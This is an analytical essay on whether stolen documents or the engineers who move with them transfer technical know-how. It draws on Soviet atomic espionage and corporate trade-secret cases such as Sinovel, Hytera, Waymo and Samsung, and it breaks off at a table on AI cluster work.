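The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, with the British mission. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, reports that he worked on enriching uranium in New York and then spent almost two years at Los Alamos. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave a courier a description and diagram of the plutonium bomb.

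*Notes on Dark Sun*, which quotes a history of the hydrogen bomb, reports that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, was reviewing a new batch of about 3,000 stolen pages in September 1944. It also reports that a physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes. Ding copied more pages than that from Google, but he had nobody like Kurchatov to read them.

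The Soviet scientists who read the stolen documents were skilled physicists. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is a detailed history of the project, points out in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the Soviet Union had built a strong physics community in the 1920s and 1930s. By 1941 two of its physicists, Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, had independently calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium. Khariton later ran the laboratory that designed the Soviet bomb.

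Britain lost American help when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but they had to leave its written records behind, so they wrote a manual from memory. Fuchs was particularly helpful because he remembered so much, and he had also taken some papers. Dennis observes that Britain had Fuchs in person, while the Soviet Union had his documents.

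The table draws on the chronology of the early programmes in MacKenzie and Spinardi's paper on tacit knowledge, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

| Country | Start of development | First test | Years | Documents from a successful design team | Members of a successful design team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed reports | None |
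| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | A manual from memory and a few papers | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known | None |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Scraps that Soviet advisers left behind | None |

France took no longer than Britain, although it had neither documents nor designers from an earlier programme. Some French scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but on producing nuclear material rather than on the bomb. France also started later, when much more nuclear science was public. Judging by years alone, documents would seem to help most and experienced people not at all, which is hard to believe.

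### Why the Soviet Union and Britain are hard to compare

Stalin made the bomb the Soviet Union's top priority two weeks after Hiroshima. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, he told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, including miners and construction workers. At the start of 1952 the British programme had just over 5,000 staff, excluding industrial workers, and only about a fifth worked on weapons. Other parts of the British government resisted releasing skilled people to the programme, and it had less money for producing plutonium.

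The starting dates are also misleading. In 1941 Soviet intelligence obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb, and Kurchatov had run a small project since 1943. The Soviet Union therefore had at least two years of preparation before the four years shown in the table.

This affects the result of the formula given earlier, (P − F) / (P − H). H should be the time that the Soviet Union would have needed with Los Alamos scientists on its own staff and Stalin's resources behind them. Nobody knows that figure, because no Los Alamos scientist joined the Soviet project. Suppose the Soviet Union needed four years with the stolen reports (F) and would have needed six without them (P). If H was three years, the ratio is two-thirds. With Britain's five years as H, the ratio rises to 2, as though the documents saved twice as much time as the practitioners would have.

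Foreign practitioners did help with other parts of the work. About 200 people came from Germany, many of them to work on uranium enrichment. Nikolaus Riehl, who had produced uranium metal for the German project, became a key figure at a Soviet plant that made the metal, and received the Soviet Union's highest honour after the 1949 test.

### Estimates of the time saved

Several people with good knowledge of one side or the other have estimated how much sooner the Soviet Union got its bomb:

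- Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report from November 1950.
- The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that Fuchs and three others had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.
- Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the Soviet project, said one or two years at most, in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).
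- Khariton said two or three years, in an interview with Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*.
- Holloway's book, as Carnegie Quarterly summarizes it, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate for a Soviet bomb without espionage. This implies a saving of roughly one and a half to three years.
- History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate that Fuchs saved six months to two years.

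Most of these figures lie between one and three years, although the people giving them had different reasons to exaggerate or play down the spying. Khariton's figure deserves particular weight because it is the highest on the list, even though he had good reason to give a low one. In the early 1990s former intelligence officers were claiming much of the credit for the bomb, and Khariton and Smirnov rejected that claim in *The Khariton version*. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* quotes Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a senior official of the Russian intelligence service, as saying that nobody could simply look at an atomic bomb and copy it.

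The estimates agree but may still be inaccurate, because they all rest on a guess about how long the work would have taken without the reports. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, thinks the saving is very hard to quantify because Soviet scientists also did all of the work independently. Kurchatov originally expected to have a bomb in 1947 and was about two years late, even with the American design, so an estimate of how long the work would have taken without it could easily be wrong by as much.

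In 1946, before Fuchs was exposed, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to History Today. The forecasters didn't know how much the Soviets had stolen, so they were in effect predicting an unaided programme. As a partial check, their dates suggest the spying saved between a few months and four years.

### Why Soviet physicists repeated the American work

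Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, suspected for years that the reports were a trap to make the Soviet Union waste money on something impossible. He also distrusted the physicists. Immediately after the 1949 test, he asked a scientist who had watched an American explosion in 1946 whether this one had looked the same. The scientists could expect severe punishment if the bomb failed, so they had good reason to check everything. Khariton told Higgins that they had sketches but not all the calculations, and had to "do all the sums ourselves" to rule out disinformation.

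Secrecy also led Soviet scientists to repeat work. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues about the spying, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and let them find the results themselves. He gained a reputation for extraordinary intuition, and some colleagues assumed that another secret group was working on the same problems.

MacKenzie and Spinardi read this history as evidence that building the bomb required tacit knowledge. Khariton at first asked for 70 people to design it, and an official asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later wrote that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the amount of experimental work. MacKenzie and Spinardi reason that copying the bomb should have been much easier if the reports had contained the necessary know-how.

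However, Khariton's explanation to Higgins weakens that argument. If a team repeats a calculation because its boss suspects a trick, this does not show that the original was insufficient. The checking used up some of the time that the documents could have saved, but it also taught the Soviet scientists how to do the work. For both reasons, it is impossible to say how far a more trusting reader could have got with the same documents.

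The Soviet project's trouble with manufacturing is better evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Khariton's scientists knew little about turning a laboratory device into something a factory could make, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as his deputy. Another senior engineer took over the electrical system, and neither of them came from Los Alamos. The scientists lacked manufacturing skill, but Soviet industry already had people who could supply much of it.

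In some areas, British scientists had the experience but lacked the documents. They could list the parts of the bomb and explain the principle, but they had to repeat experiments because the detailed numbers were still at Los Alamos. A stolen notebook would have saved them that work. They also knew little about the metallurgy of plutonium, since Los Alamos had divided the work among many people and the British mission had not covered all of it. In 1944 British planners expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all their atomic research, less than a tenth of what the programme eventually employed. Having practitioners didn't prevent this underestimate, although the planners made it before the Los Alamos scientists had come home.

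### Uranium, plutonium and the pace of the work

Even a perfect copy of the American drawings would have been useless without plutonium. To make plutonium, the Soviet Union needed uranium, then a reactor, then a chemical plant. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that in August 1945 the government did not know where the uranium would come from. Geologists did not find large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany until 1946. By 1951, about half the project's workforce was mining uranium or looking for it.

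In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By some estimates, all of the spying together saved the same amount of time.

Material shortages also affect how to count the time that documents saved. Suppose one group needs M years to produce the plutonium, while another needs D years to design and build the rest of the bomb. If they work side by side, the first test comes after

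max(M, D)

If producing the plutonium takes four years, stolen drawings that cut design time from six years to four bring the test forward by two years. Drawings that cut design time from four years to two save the designers just as much work but don't bring the test forward, because the plutonium still takes four years. Faster plutonium production brings the test forward only when production takes longer than design. In that case, a spy in a reactor laboratory may be worth more than one who can describe the finished weapon.

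There is fairly good evidence that M determined the pace of work in the Soviet Union. The country's first production reactor was out of action for a year. Khariton told Higgins that a plutonium shortage probably left the country without any bombs after the 1949 test until a second test two years later. Uranium enrichment went even worse. Although Fuchs had reported on it in detail, it produced nothing suitable for a weapon until 1951. Wellerstein writes that the Soviet scientists had to work out most of the production processes themselves.

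But the reports could also have saved time by showing what would not work. Fuchs passed on measurements of a property of plutonium that had forced Los Alamos to give up its first design for a plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure. Without his warning, they might have prepared the same design, discovered the problem only when their reactor produced a sample, and had to start again.

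Pakistan's case shows that a nuclear programme can be held back by more than a lack of nuclear material. According to press reports that Dennis treats cautiously, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. An American official told reporters that having the recipe does not mean you can bake the cake at the first attempt, and Dennis thinks the gift hardly accelerated the Pakistani programme.

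### Two groups working on the hydrogen bomb

In 1948 Fuchs supplied papers on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet leadership responded by setting up two groups. Zeldovich's group saw the papers, but Igor Tamm's group, which included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov, did not. This is close to an experiment on the value of stolen documents, because both groups belonged to the same programme and had excellent scientists.

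Sakharov devised the first Soviet hydrogen bomb without Fuchs's papers, and the country tested it in August 1953. The main design in those papers did not work. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, reports that Soviet scientists kept trying to develop it until early 1954. American scientists had already given up on the same idea, and in 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe predicted that anyone relying on Fuchs's information would fail as they had.

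Fuchs's 1945 papers were much safer to follow than his later ones because they described a bomb that then exploded in New Mexico and over Nagasaki, while the later papers described only a proposal. The later papers also contained an idea that turned out to be important for the modern hydrogen bomb, but Soviet physicists did not recognize its significance in the late 1940s. Neither did the Americans who had thought of it, so having the practitioners would not have helped in this case.

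### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials wondered how many more could follow. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to produce a credible bomb design using only public sources. The design had to be good enough to give a small country significant influence over its foreign relations. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes the project, which the laboratory called the Nth Country Experiment.

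The physicists worked part-time for three years. They read what they could find in a university library and used a computer to model their ideas. When they wanted a test, they sent a written description of it through an intermediary to experienced bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. After they finished in 1967, a weapons designer told them that their bomb would probably have produced an explosion about as large as the one at Hiroshima.

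This result is evidence against the strongest claims for tacit knowledge in weapons design, since the three had no teacher and no stolen files. As one of them later said, they had a large advantage over the first designers because they knew that a bomb could work. The result also suggests that stolen drawings were worth much less by the 1960s. Three part-time researchers could by then produce a credible design using a library, so stolen drawings could have saved them at most three years of part-time work.

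A credible design on paper is still far from a weapons programme. The physicists did not have to produce nuclear material, which Nautilus identifies as the real limit, or train factory workers to make the parts. They also did not have to run their own tests. A real programme has to build the equipment, run the experiment and decide whether an odd reading means a bad design or a badly fitted instrument. The three physicists got their results from people who had already learned to do this, so they relied on practitioners' judgement for every result even though they never spoke to them.

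### How the reports affected Soviet decisions

Kurchatov wrote during the war that espionage had let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gives a possible example. The United States had built three plants to enrich uranium by three processes, because nobody knew which was best, and Fuchs had worked on the one that proved far superior. Holloway says that the Soviet Union nevertheless pursued every route to bomb material, while MacKenzie and Spinardi write that Fuchs's reports and an official American history gave the Soviet Union the confidence to try fewer approaches at once. So the reports narrowed the search, though probably by less than the Joint Committee assumed.

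The documents had a clearer effect on the choice of a first bomb. Khariton's team already had its own design and was reluctant to drop it. Peter Kapitsa, one of the country's leading physicists, told Stalin that copying the long and expensive American route was a mistake. But the American bomb had worked, relations with the United States were getting worse, and failure would be dangerous for everyone involved, so the team copied it. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested its own design, which according to Khariton was much smaller and twice as powerful. The designers could evidently have built a good bomb without the American plans, but the plans gave them one they could build first without much risk of failure.

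Hiroshima had given every country some of the same confidence by proving that a bomb was possible. The stolen reports added confidence in a particular design, and the Soviet government could act on it because it could put hundreds of thousands of people to work on mines, reactors and factories. Iraq's later programme, by contrast, had produced no bomb by 1991, although from the mid-1970s it had collected published research, obtained computer programs relevant to weapons and bought advanced equipment from Western companies. An Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 had set it back badly, and MacKenzie and Spinardi also quote a judgement that its greatest weakness was a lack of skilled people.

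## Company cases: stolen code and chip-making processes, with and without the engineers

When one company steals from another, the stolen work sometimes ends up in a product that the victim can buy and take apart. Court records may then show which files were taken, who went with them and what the receiving company made, in more detail than the East German averages or the estimates about the atomic bomb. Linwei Ding's company never made a product, but several other companies that received stolen work did.

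These cases can be compared by what files moved, whether practitioners moved with them, what the receiver could already do, and whether a working product followed. Judges and juries usually decide whether somebody broke the law, and they seldom estimate how long the receiver would have needed to build a working product on its own.

### Turbine software that worked within months

Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, bought software from the American company AMSC to control the flow of electricity from its turbines to the grid. China was then tightening its rules for wind farms to require that turbines stay connected through a brief drop in voltage, because a small fault on the grid could otherwise make a whole wind farm switch off. AMSC had written an upgrade that kept turbines connected during these drops.

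Sinovel got the upgrade from Dejan Karabasevic, who ran automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. He copied the source code from a computer in Wisconsin on 7 March 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group for Theft*. GBH (2018) reported that AMSC had encrypted the software it sold and was fairly sure nobody at Sinovel could have cracked it without inside help.

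With the upgraded code, Sinovel could add the new function to its 1.5-megawatt turbines and cancel its orders from AMSC, according to Greentech Media. Austrian police arrested Karabasevic on 1 July, so he had less than four months to help if the work began with the March download. Eco-Business' *China's Sinovel charged with stealing trade secrets* reports that Sinovel also loaded software compiled from the stolen code into turbines in Massachusetts, and that AMSC alleged in Chinese courts that the code was running in more than 1,000 turbines in China.

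An Austrian court convicted Karabasevic in a case that included modifying the software, not just copying it, before he sold it, according to Power Magazine's *AMSC Former Employee Convicted in Sinovel Intellectual Property Case*. By AMSC's account in PI Magazine Asia's *Sinovel Indicted for Stealing Trade Secrets*, Sinovel promised him a six-year contract worth $1.7 million but paid him $20,000 and never employed him. Perhaps Sinovel no longer needed him once the code worked, or perhaps his arrest prevented it from hiring him.

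Among the company cases, this is the clearest success for stolen code, largely because Sinovel already had machines that ran AMSC's software. It built and serviced the turbines, and had been AMSC's largest customer. A company that stole training code for Nvidia GPUs and owned a similar cluster would be in a comparable position.

The court put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million, but that figure doesn't measure how much development work Sinovel saved. When Sinovel stopped buying, AMSC lost a customer that had provided most of its revenue and had agreed to buy more than $800 million of products and services. The Chinese wind market was shrinking that spring, so Sinovel had another reason to cancel orders.

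### Radios built with Motorola's code and Motorola's engineers

Hytera, a Chinese manufacturer that sells two-way radios to governments and emergency services, competes mainly with Motorola. In 2006 Hytera was struggling to develop digital radios as good as Motorola's. Its chief executive approached G.S. Kok, a Motorola engineer in Malaysia, in June 2007, and offered him shares later worth about $2.5 million. Two more Motorola engineers followed. They brought more than 10,000 technical documents, including the source code.

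Kok was surprised to find on arriving at Hytera that three years of work had not produced a working prototype, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The same order mentions a 2007 prototype by another Hytera employee that used completely different technology. That prototype may not have worked well, or Kok may have arrived before it was finished. Either way, Hytera already had a team that knew the problem, although it had got stuck.

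Kok first asked for people, writing that Hytera needed an "injection of subject matter experts" to overtake Motorola. But in June 2008 one of the new recruits, who was secretly being paid by both companies, downloaded more than a hundred Motorola documents because Hytera had sent him specific questions about problems with its own radios. So a team that already included a Motorola engineer still wanted Motorola's documents. Hytera also knew which documents to ask for, whereas Ding's colleagues in Shanghai probably wouldn't have known.

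Hytera entered the market in 2010, and trial witnesses described its radios as functionally indistinguishable from Motorola's. Hamilton (2024), writing for a federal appeals court in *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd*, notes that Hytera's engineers had inserted parts of Motorola's code directly. Both companies' programs had the same minor coding errors in exactly the same places. An engineer rebuilding the software from memory or from a specification would be very unlikely to reproduce those errors, so Hytera relied on the files themselves for those parts.

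Hytera took about three years from the first approach to Kok to the first radio. Its experts told the court that the theft had saved only about six months, but the trial judge did not believe them. He found that Hytera had saved $73.6 million in research and development, and that by January 2021 it still had no comparable radio designed without Motorola's secrets. The lack of such a radio is weaker evidence of the time saved than it looks, because a company already selling a good radio has little reason to develop a second one from scratch, at least until it is sued.

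After the jury's verdict in February 2020, Hytera did try to remove Motorola's work. An outside consultant and an expert witness led 100 Hytera engineers in a redesign that took about 18 months. Part of it followed a "clean room" procedure:

- One team reviewed the old code and decided which parts had to go.
- A second team wrote general requirements for the replacements.
- A third team, which had no access to the old code or to engineers who had worked on it, wrote new programs to meet those requirements.

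Hytera started with 1.3 million lines of code. According to the consultant's figures, the engineers removed more than 500,000 and added more than 300,000. The third team produced a working replacement for two of Motorola's modules, and later a voice-activated transmission feature that the first redesigned radios lacked. So engineers could rebuild at least some functions from a written description, but colleagues who knew the old system wrote that description, and the new modules fitted into a structure inherited from Motorola.

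The district court ruled in 2025 that the redesigned radios were substantially the same product. Many of the changes were superficial, such as new names for functions, and the software's layers stayed as they were. Hytera owed about $70 million in royalties and interest. Appeal judges later seemed unsure that the ruling was correct, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign*. Whether or not the ruling stands, the partial redesign took eighteen months, which makes the six-month claim even harder to believe. Lawyers and reviewers slowed the redesign, but Hytera by then had a decade's experience of the system, and its engineers knew far more than they had in 2007.

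The same record is also evidence that a thief can do more than copy. Hytera's later code ran on a new chip and had functions that the earlier version lacked. Motorola's expert acknowledged that the new code was "light years away" from the old. Much of that was Hytera's own work, and the company had plenty of time to learn from what it stole. A company that sells stolen working software for ten years and repairs it for customers develops practitioners of its own.

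Hytera pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy charge in 2025, and a judge fined it $50 million in March 2026. The judge put Motorola's lost profits at $214 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026).

### Waymo, Uber and a product that nobody had finished

Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, left in early 2016 with more than 14,000 internal documents, Courthouse News reported. He founded Ottomotto, which Uber agreed to buy for stock worth $680 million. Google's project later became a separate company, Waymo, which sued Uber in 2017.

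Uber therefore had a leading practitioner, some of his former colleagues, plenty of money, its own research group and perhaps the files. It still didn't produce a driverless taxi. By August 2020 the only paid driverless rides in the United States were in Waymo's cars in Phoenix, according to *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (Rosenblatt, 2020). Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, that year and later partnered with Waymo (Fortune, 2025).

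Whether Uber used the files is still disputed. The companies settled in February 2018 for a stake in Uber worth about $245 million, according to NPR (2018). In a statement quoted in FreightWaves' *Uber reaches settlement with Waymo in trade secrets trial*, Uber's new chief executive denied that any Waymo secrets had reached the company. The settlement provided for an independent software expert to check. In 2019 Uber told investors that the expert had made adverse findings about "certain functions" in its software, according to Silicon UK's *Uber Still Using Waymo Technology*. Uber would probably have to pay for a licence or change the design. So some of Waymo's technology apparently reached Uber, though the findings don't establish whether it came from a document or somebody's memory.

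Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of the 33 counts against him. That count concerned a file covering the project's goals and measurements, and the problems the team had overcome. The file is a good example of negative knowledge, and a rival could learn from it even without the code. Levandowski was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

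Uber's failure does not show that files and people are both useless. Uber fired Levandowski during the lawsuit, and its engineers then had to avoid anything that looked like Waymo's work. More importantly, Waymo had no commercial driverless service in 2016. Sinovel and Hytera stole code for finished products, but Levandowski could only take files from an unfinished project. His files were more like Klaus Fuchs's papers on the hydrogen bomb, which described an unfinished design, than his papers on the plutonium bomb, which described one that worked.

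### Stolen recipes for memory chips

A chip plant makes memory by putting a disc of silicon through hundreds of steps, such as coating, etching and heating. The "process" is the full sequence, with the temperature, gas, pressure and duration of each step. Engineers can write all this down, which makes much of a process codified knowledge. But the right settings depend on the machines, and small errors build up over the steps until most of the chips fail. A company that receives a complete written process therefore still has to adjust it to its own plant.

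Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company founded in 2016, had never made memory chips. It hired UMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, to develop the technology. UMC put a former head of Micron's Taiwanese memory business in charge of the work, and he recruited other Micron employees. American prosecutors alleged that one of them had downloaded more than 900 of Micron's files. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine.

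In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney found Jinhua itself not guilty after a non-jury trial, because prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's data, according to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*. The two companies had already settled their own dispute, according to Micron in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*.

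By the time of the acquittal, Jinhua had already failed to start mass production on schedule. In October 2018 the US government barred it from buying American components, software or technology, as GDN Online's *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations* recounts. Within days UMC stopped its development work, and American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from Jinhua's new plant. Jinhua lost machines, spare parts and experienced help all at once, so nobody can say which loss mattered most, or whether Micron's process would have worked there.

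ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company founded in the same year, did much better. South Korean prosecutors have brought several cases against former employees of Samsung, the world's largest memory maker for most of the past three decades, for taking its processes to CXMT. In February 2025 a court in Seoul sentenced one former manager to seven years in prison. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten more people over a newer generation of memory, alleging that one engineer had copied about 600 process steps into a notebook by hand before leaving Samsung.

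The engineer was an expert with years of practice and was about to join CXMT in person. The notebook suggests that the engineer still didn't trust memory for 600 steps and thought written notes were worth the risk. According to prosecutors, CXMT also hired a group of experienced Samsung people, who adapted the process to CXMT's own equipment. By 2023, CXMT had become the first Chinese company to make memory of that generation. If the charges are accurate, both the notes and the engineers contributed to this result. CXMT also had machines and a working plant, which Jinhua lacked.

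### Liang Mong-song and the value of one person

Liang Mong-song spent 17 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, and helped lead its research. He left in 2009, taught at a university in South Korea and formally joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung had started making chips with 14-nanometre transistors, a few months before TSMC's comparable process was ready.

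Liang moved again in 2017, to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC had struggled for years with the 28-nanometre generation, but by 2019 it was mass-producing chips with its own 14-nanometre process. In a resignation letter leaked in December 2020, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology in about three years, which would take most companies ten years or more. In 2022 the Canadian firm TechInsights found a 7-nanometre-class chip made by SMIC.

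Taken at face value, Liang's letter implies a saving of about seven years. But he wrote it during a quarrel with SMIC's board, which had appointed another senior executive without telling him in advance, so he had good reason to emphasize his own contribution. He stayed at SMIC in the end. Samsung and SMIC also had thousands of engineers and billions of dollars of equipment before he arrived.

Still, this case best supports the view that know-how stays with people. TSMC argued that Liang had passed its secrets to Samsung, but nobody has shown that he took an archive like Hytera's, and by 2017 his knowledge of TSMC's processes was eight years old. SMIC was probably paying mainly for his judgement about which problems to work on and in what order. Liang could apply that judgement because SMIC already had engineers to carry out his decisions. A three-person start-up like Ding's would have gained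 much less from hiring him.

A more recent leak from TSMC had a much narrower purpose. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over confidential data on TSMC's two-nanometre process, its most advanced at the time. One of them had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, and prosecutors alleged that he got former colleagues to supply the data so that Tokyo Electron's etching machines would meet TSMC's requirements. Prosecutors sought up to 14 years in prison, and in December they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Tokyo Electron said it had dismissed the employee and found no sign that the data had reached third parties.

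A toolmaker already knows how to build etching machines and lacks only its customer's exact conditions and test results. A few photographs of a screen could therefore be valuable to it, even though it can't make two-nanometre chips from such data and doesn't need to. They would be almost useless to a company starting a chip plant.

### When the engineers left and the documents stayed

In October 2022, new US export rules barred "US persons", including citizens, permanent residents and companies, from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence. Within days, American toolmakers withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Chinese plants kept their machines, manuals and recipes,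 but lost some of the people who knew them best.

China's chip production kept growing, from about 324 billion chips in 2022 to 351 billion in 2023 and 451 billion in 2024, according to official statistics. Most of these were older types that the rule didn't cover, so the totals are weak evidence of what happened at the plants it did cover. But advanced production continued too. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, and YMTC kept selling memory with more than 200 layers of cells, which was close to the best in the world.

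This is weaker evidence against the view that know-how stays with people than it first appears, because most of the engineers at these plants were Chinese and stayed. They had worked alongside American specialists for years and had presumably learned a lot from them, and specialists from other countries could still help for a time. The plants therefore still had their own teams and routines after they lost outside support.

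The rule also limited new machines and parts, and the US put YMTC on its trade blacklist that December. YMTC cut jobs and its expansion slowed, but a shortage of machines could explain both, even if YMTC lost no know-how. The comparison with Jinhua is more informative, because Jinhua lost its foreign engineers while it was still setting up its first plant and could not go on, whereas YMTC and SMIC lost theirs after years of production and were able to keep operating. The plants that had already practised the work were better able to continue with documents and their own staff.

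### Disputes between AI companies

Lawsuits between AI companies have so far produced less evidence than the older cases. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who worked on its Grok models. The company alleged that Li had copied confidential files to a personal device before accepting a job at OpenAI. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

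In September xAI sued OpenAI as well, claiming that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets. The complaint described another engineer who had allegedly copied source code, and a finance executive who knew how xAI built data centres so quickly. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that xAI had described misconduct by its former employees but hadn't alleged facts showing that OpenAI itself had encouraged the theft or used the secrets.

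xAI's suit against OpenAI covers three different kinds of know-how: code, research plans, and experience in organizing construction. The last is probably the hardest to copy from a file. But the ruling concerned only what xAI had alleged, so it is no evidence about what anyone took or how useful it was.

The effect would be difficult to measure even with full access to both companies. OpenAI had trained leading models for years before these engineers applied for jobs there. If it had adopted one of xAI's training methods, the resulting improvement would have been hard to separate from hundreds of its own. A company about as advanced as its rival can gain a great deal from a stolen idea without making a product that looks copied.

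### Thefts that never reach a court

We know about these cases because somebody noticed the theft, and some kinds of theft are much easier to notice than others. The American builders of the Massachusetts turbines helped to expose Sinovel, and Motorola's lawyers could match the coding errors in two radios. In both cases, the company that received the stolen code had copied it into a product it sold. If Hytera's engineers had read Motorola's documents and then written their own programs, Motorola would have found the theft much harder to prove.

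Stolen training code is hard to detect from outside, because the company that stole it runs it on its own cluster and customers see only the finished model. A stolen idea about how to arrange the training data leaves even less to compare with the original. So the company cases probably include too many thefts of code that went straight into products, and too few of the thefts that would matter most to an AI company.

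Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 companies receive stolen files and 40 make a working product. If victims discover half of the thefts that lead to a product but only one in twenty of the rest, they discover 20 successes and 3 failures. Someone who studied only those 23 cases would conclude that stolen files work 87 percent of the time, when the true figure is 40 percent.

The error could also go the other way, because a very capable receiver may be better at hiding what it did, and the most successful thefts would then be missing from the record. Companies sometimes keep quiet about a theft to avoid alarming investors or admitting weak security. Prosecutors choose cases they expect to win, which usually involve an employee, a download log and a suspicious job offer. Hackers who copy the same files from abroad seldom appear in court, so few court cases involve files that moved without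 a practitioner.

The United States has also prosecuted few Chinese companies, as opposed to individuals, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. Huawei is one of the exceptions. Sisak and Neumeister (2026) report in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* that a New York jury convicted the company in November 2026 of conspiring to steal trade secrets but acquitted it of racketeering. Huawei's lawyers described isolated wrongdoing by a few of its more than 200,000 employees. Huawei is one of the world's largest suppliers of network equipment and has become an important Chinese maker of AI chips. The verdict doesn't establish how much of that success, if any, depended on theft.

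### The cases compared

These cases are too few, and theft is detected too unevenly, to estimate how often theft works. But they weaken the strictest version of each view. Sinovel got working software with only brief help from one engineer, which is hard to explain if know-how stays almost entirely with people. Uber had a leading engineer from Waymo and some of Waymo's technology but no driverless taxi, so neither is sufficient by itself.

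In every successful case, the receiver already had a business, machines and engineers in the same field. Uber also had a research group, so these don't guarantee success either. In the table, "practitioners" means people from the organization whose knowledge the receiver wanted. Several entries about files rest on charges that no court has confirmed.

| Case | Files that moved | Practitioners who moved | What the receiver could already do | Working product |
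|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMSC to Sinovel | Source code for turbine control | One engineer, who adapted the code but never joined | Build and service turbines that ran AMSC's software | Yes, within months |
| Motorola to Hytera | Source code and more than 10,000 documents | Three engineers | Make radios, but not a comparable digital one | Yes, about three years after the first approach |
| Waymo to Uber | Upwards of 14,000 documents taken; use disputed | A leading engineer and some colleagues | Run its own self-driving research | No driverless taxi; sold the unit in 2020 |
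| Micron to UMC and Jinhua | More than 900 files, by the US charges; Jinhua acquitted | Several former Micron employees, at UMC | UMC made other chips; Jinhua had no experience | No mass production on schedule, after losing US supplies |
| Samsung to CXMT | Process recipes, some copied by hand | A group of engineers and managers | Run a memory plant | Yes, by 2023 |
| TSMC to Samsung and SMIC | No large archive shown | Liang Mong-song | Both ran advanced chip plants with large teams | Yes, at both |
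| TSMC to Tokyo Electron | Data on the two-nanometre process | One former TSMC engineer | Build etching machines | No known product from the data |
| Chinese chip plants after October 2022 | None; documents and machines stayed | US specialists left | Already in production with their own staff | Yes, output continued |
| xAI to OpenAI | Code and other files, as xAI alleges | Several former employees, as xAI alleges | Train leading AI models | No use shown |

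## How much of the work of running AI clusters is written down

Lawsuits have revealed little about what one AI company could do with another's files. But AI companies have published a lot about how they build and run their clusters, and these publications are more direct evidence of what a theft could transfer. They can help show, for each step of the work, how much can be written down, what else the step requires, and how much is already public.

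### From chip design to a long training run

The table divides the work into seven steps. The entries on design documents and further needs are based partly on ordinary engineering practice, not on any one company's files.

| Step | What design documents hold | What the receiver still needs | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and verification | Structure, instruction set, performance targets | Design software, detailed circuit files, test programs | Main parts of Google's TPUs and their sizes |
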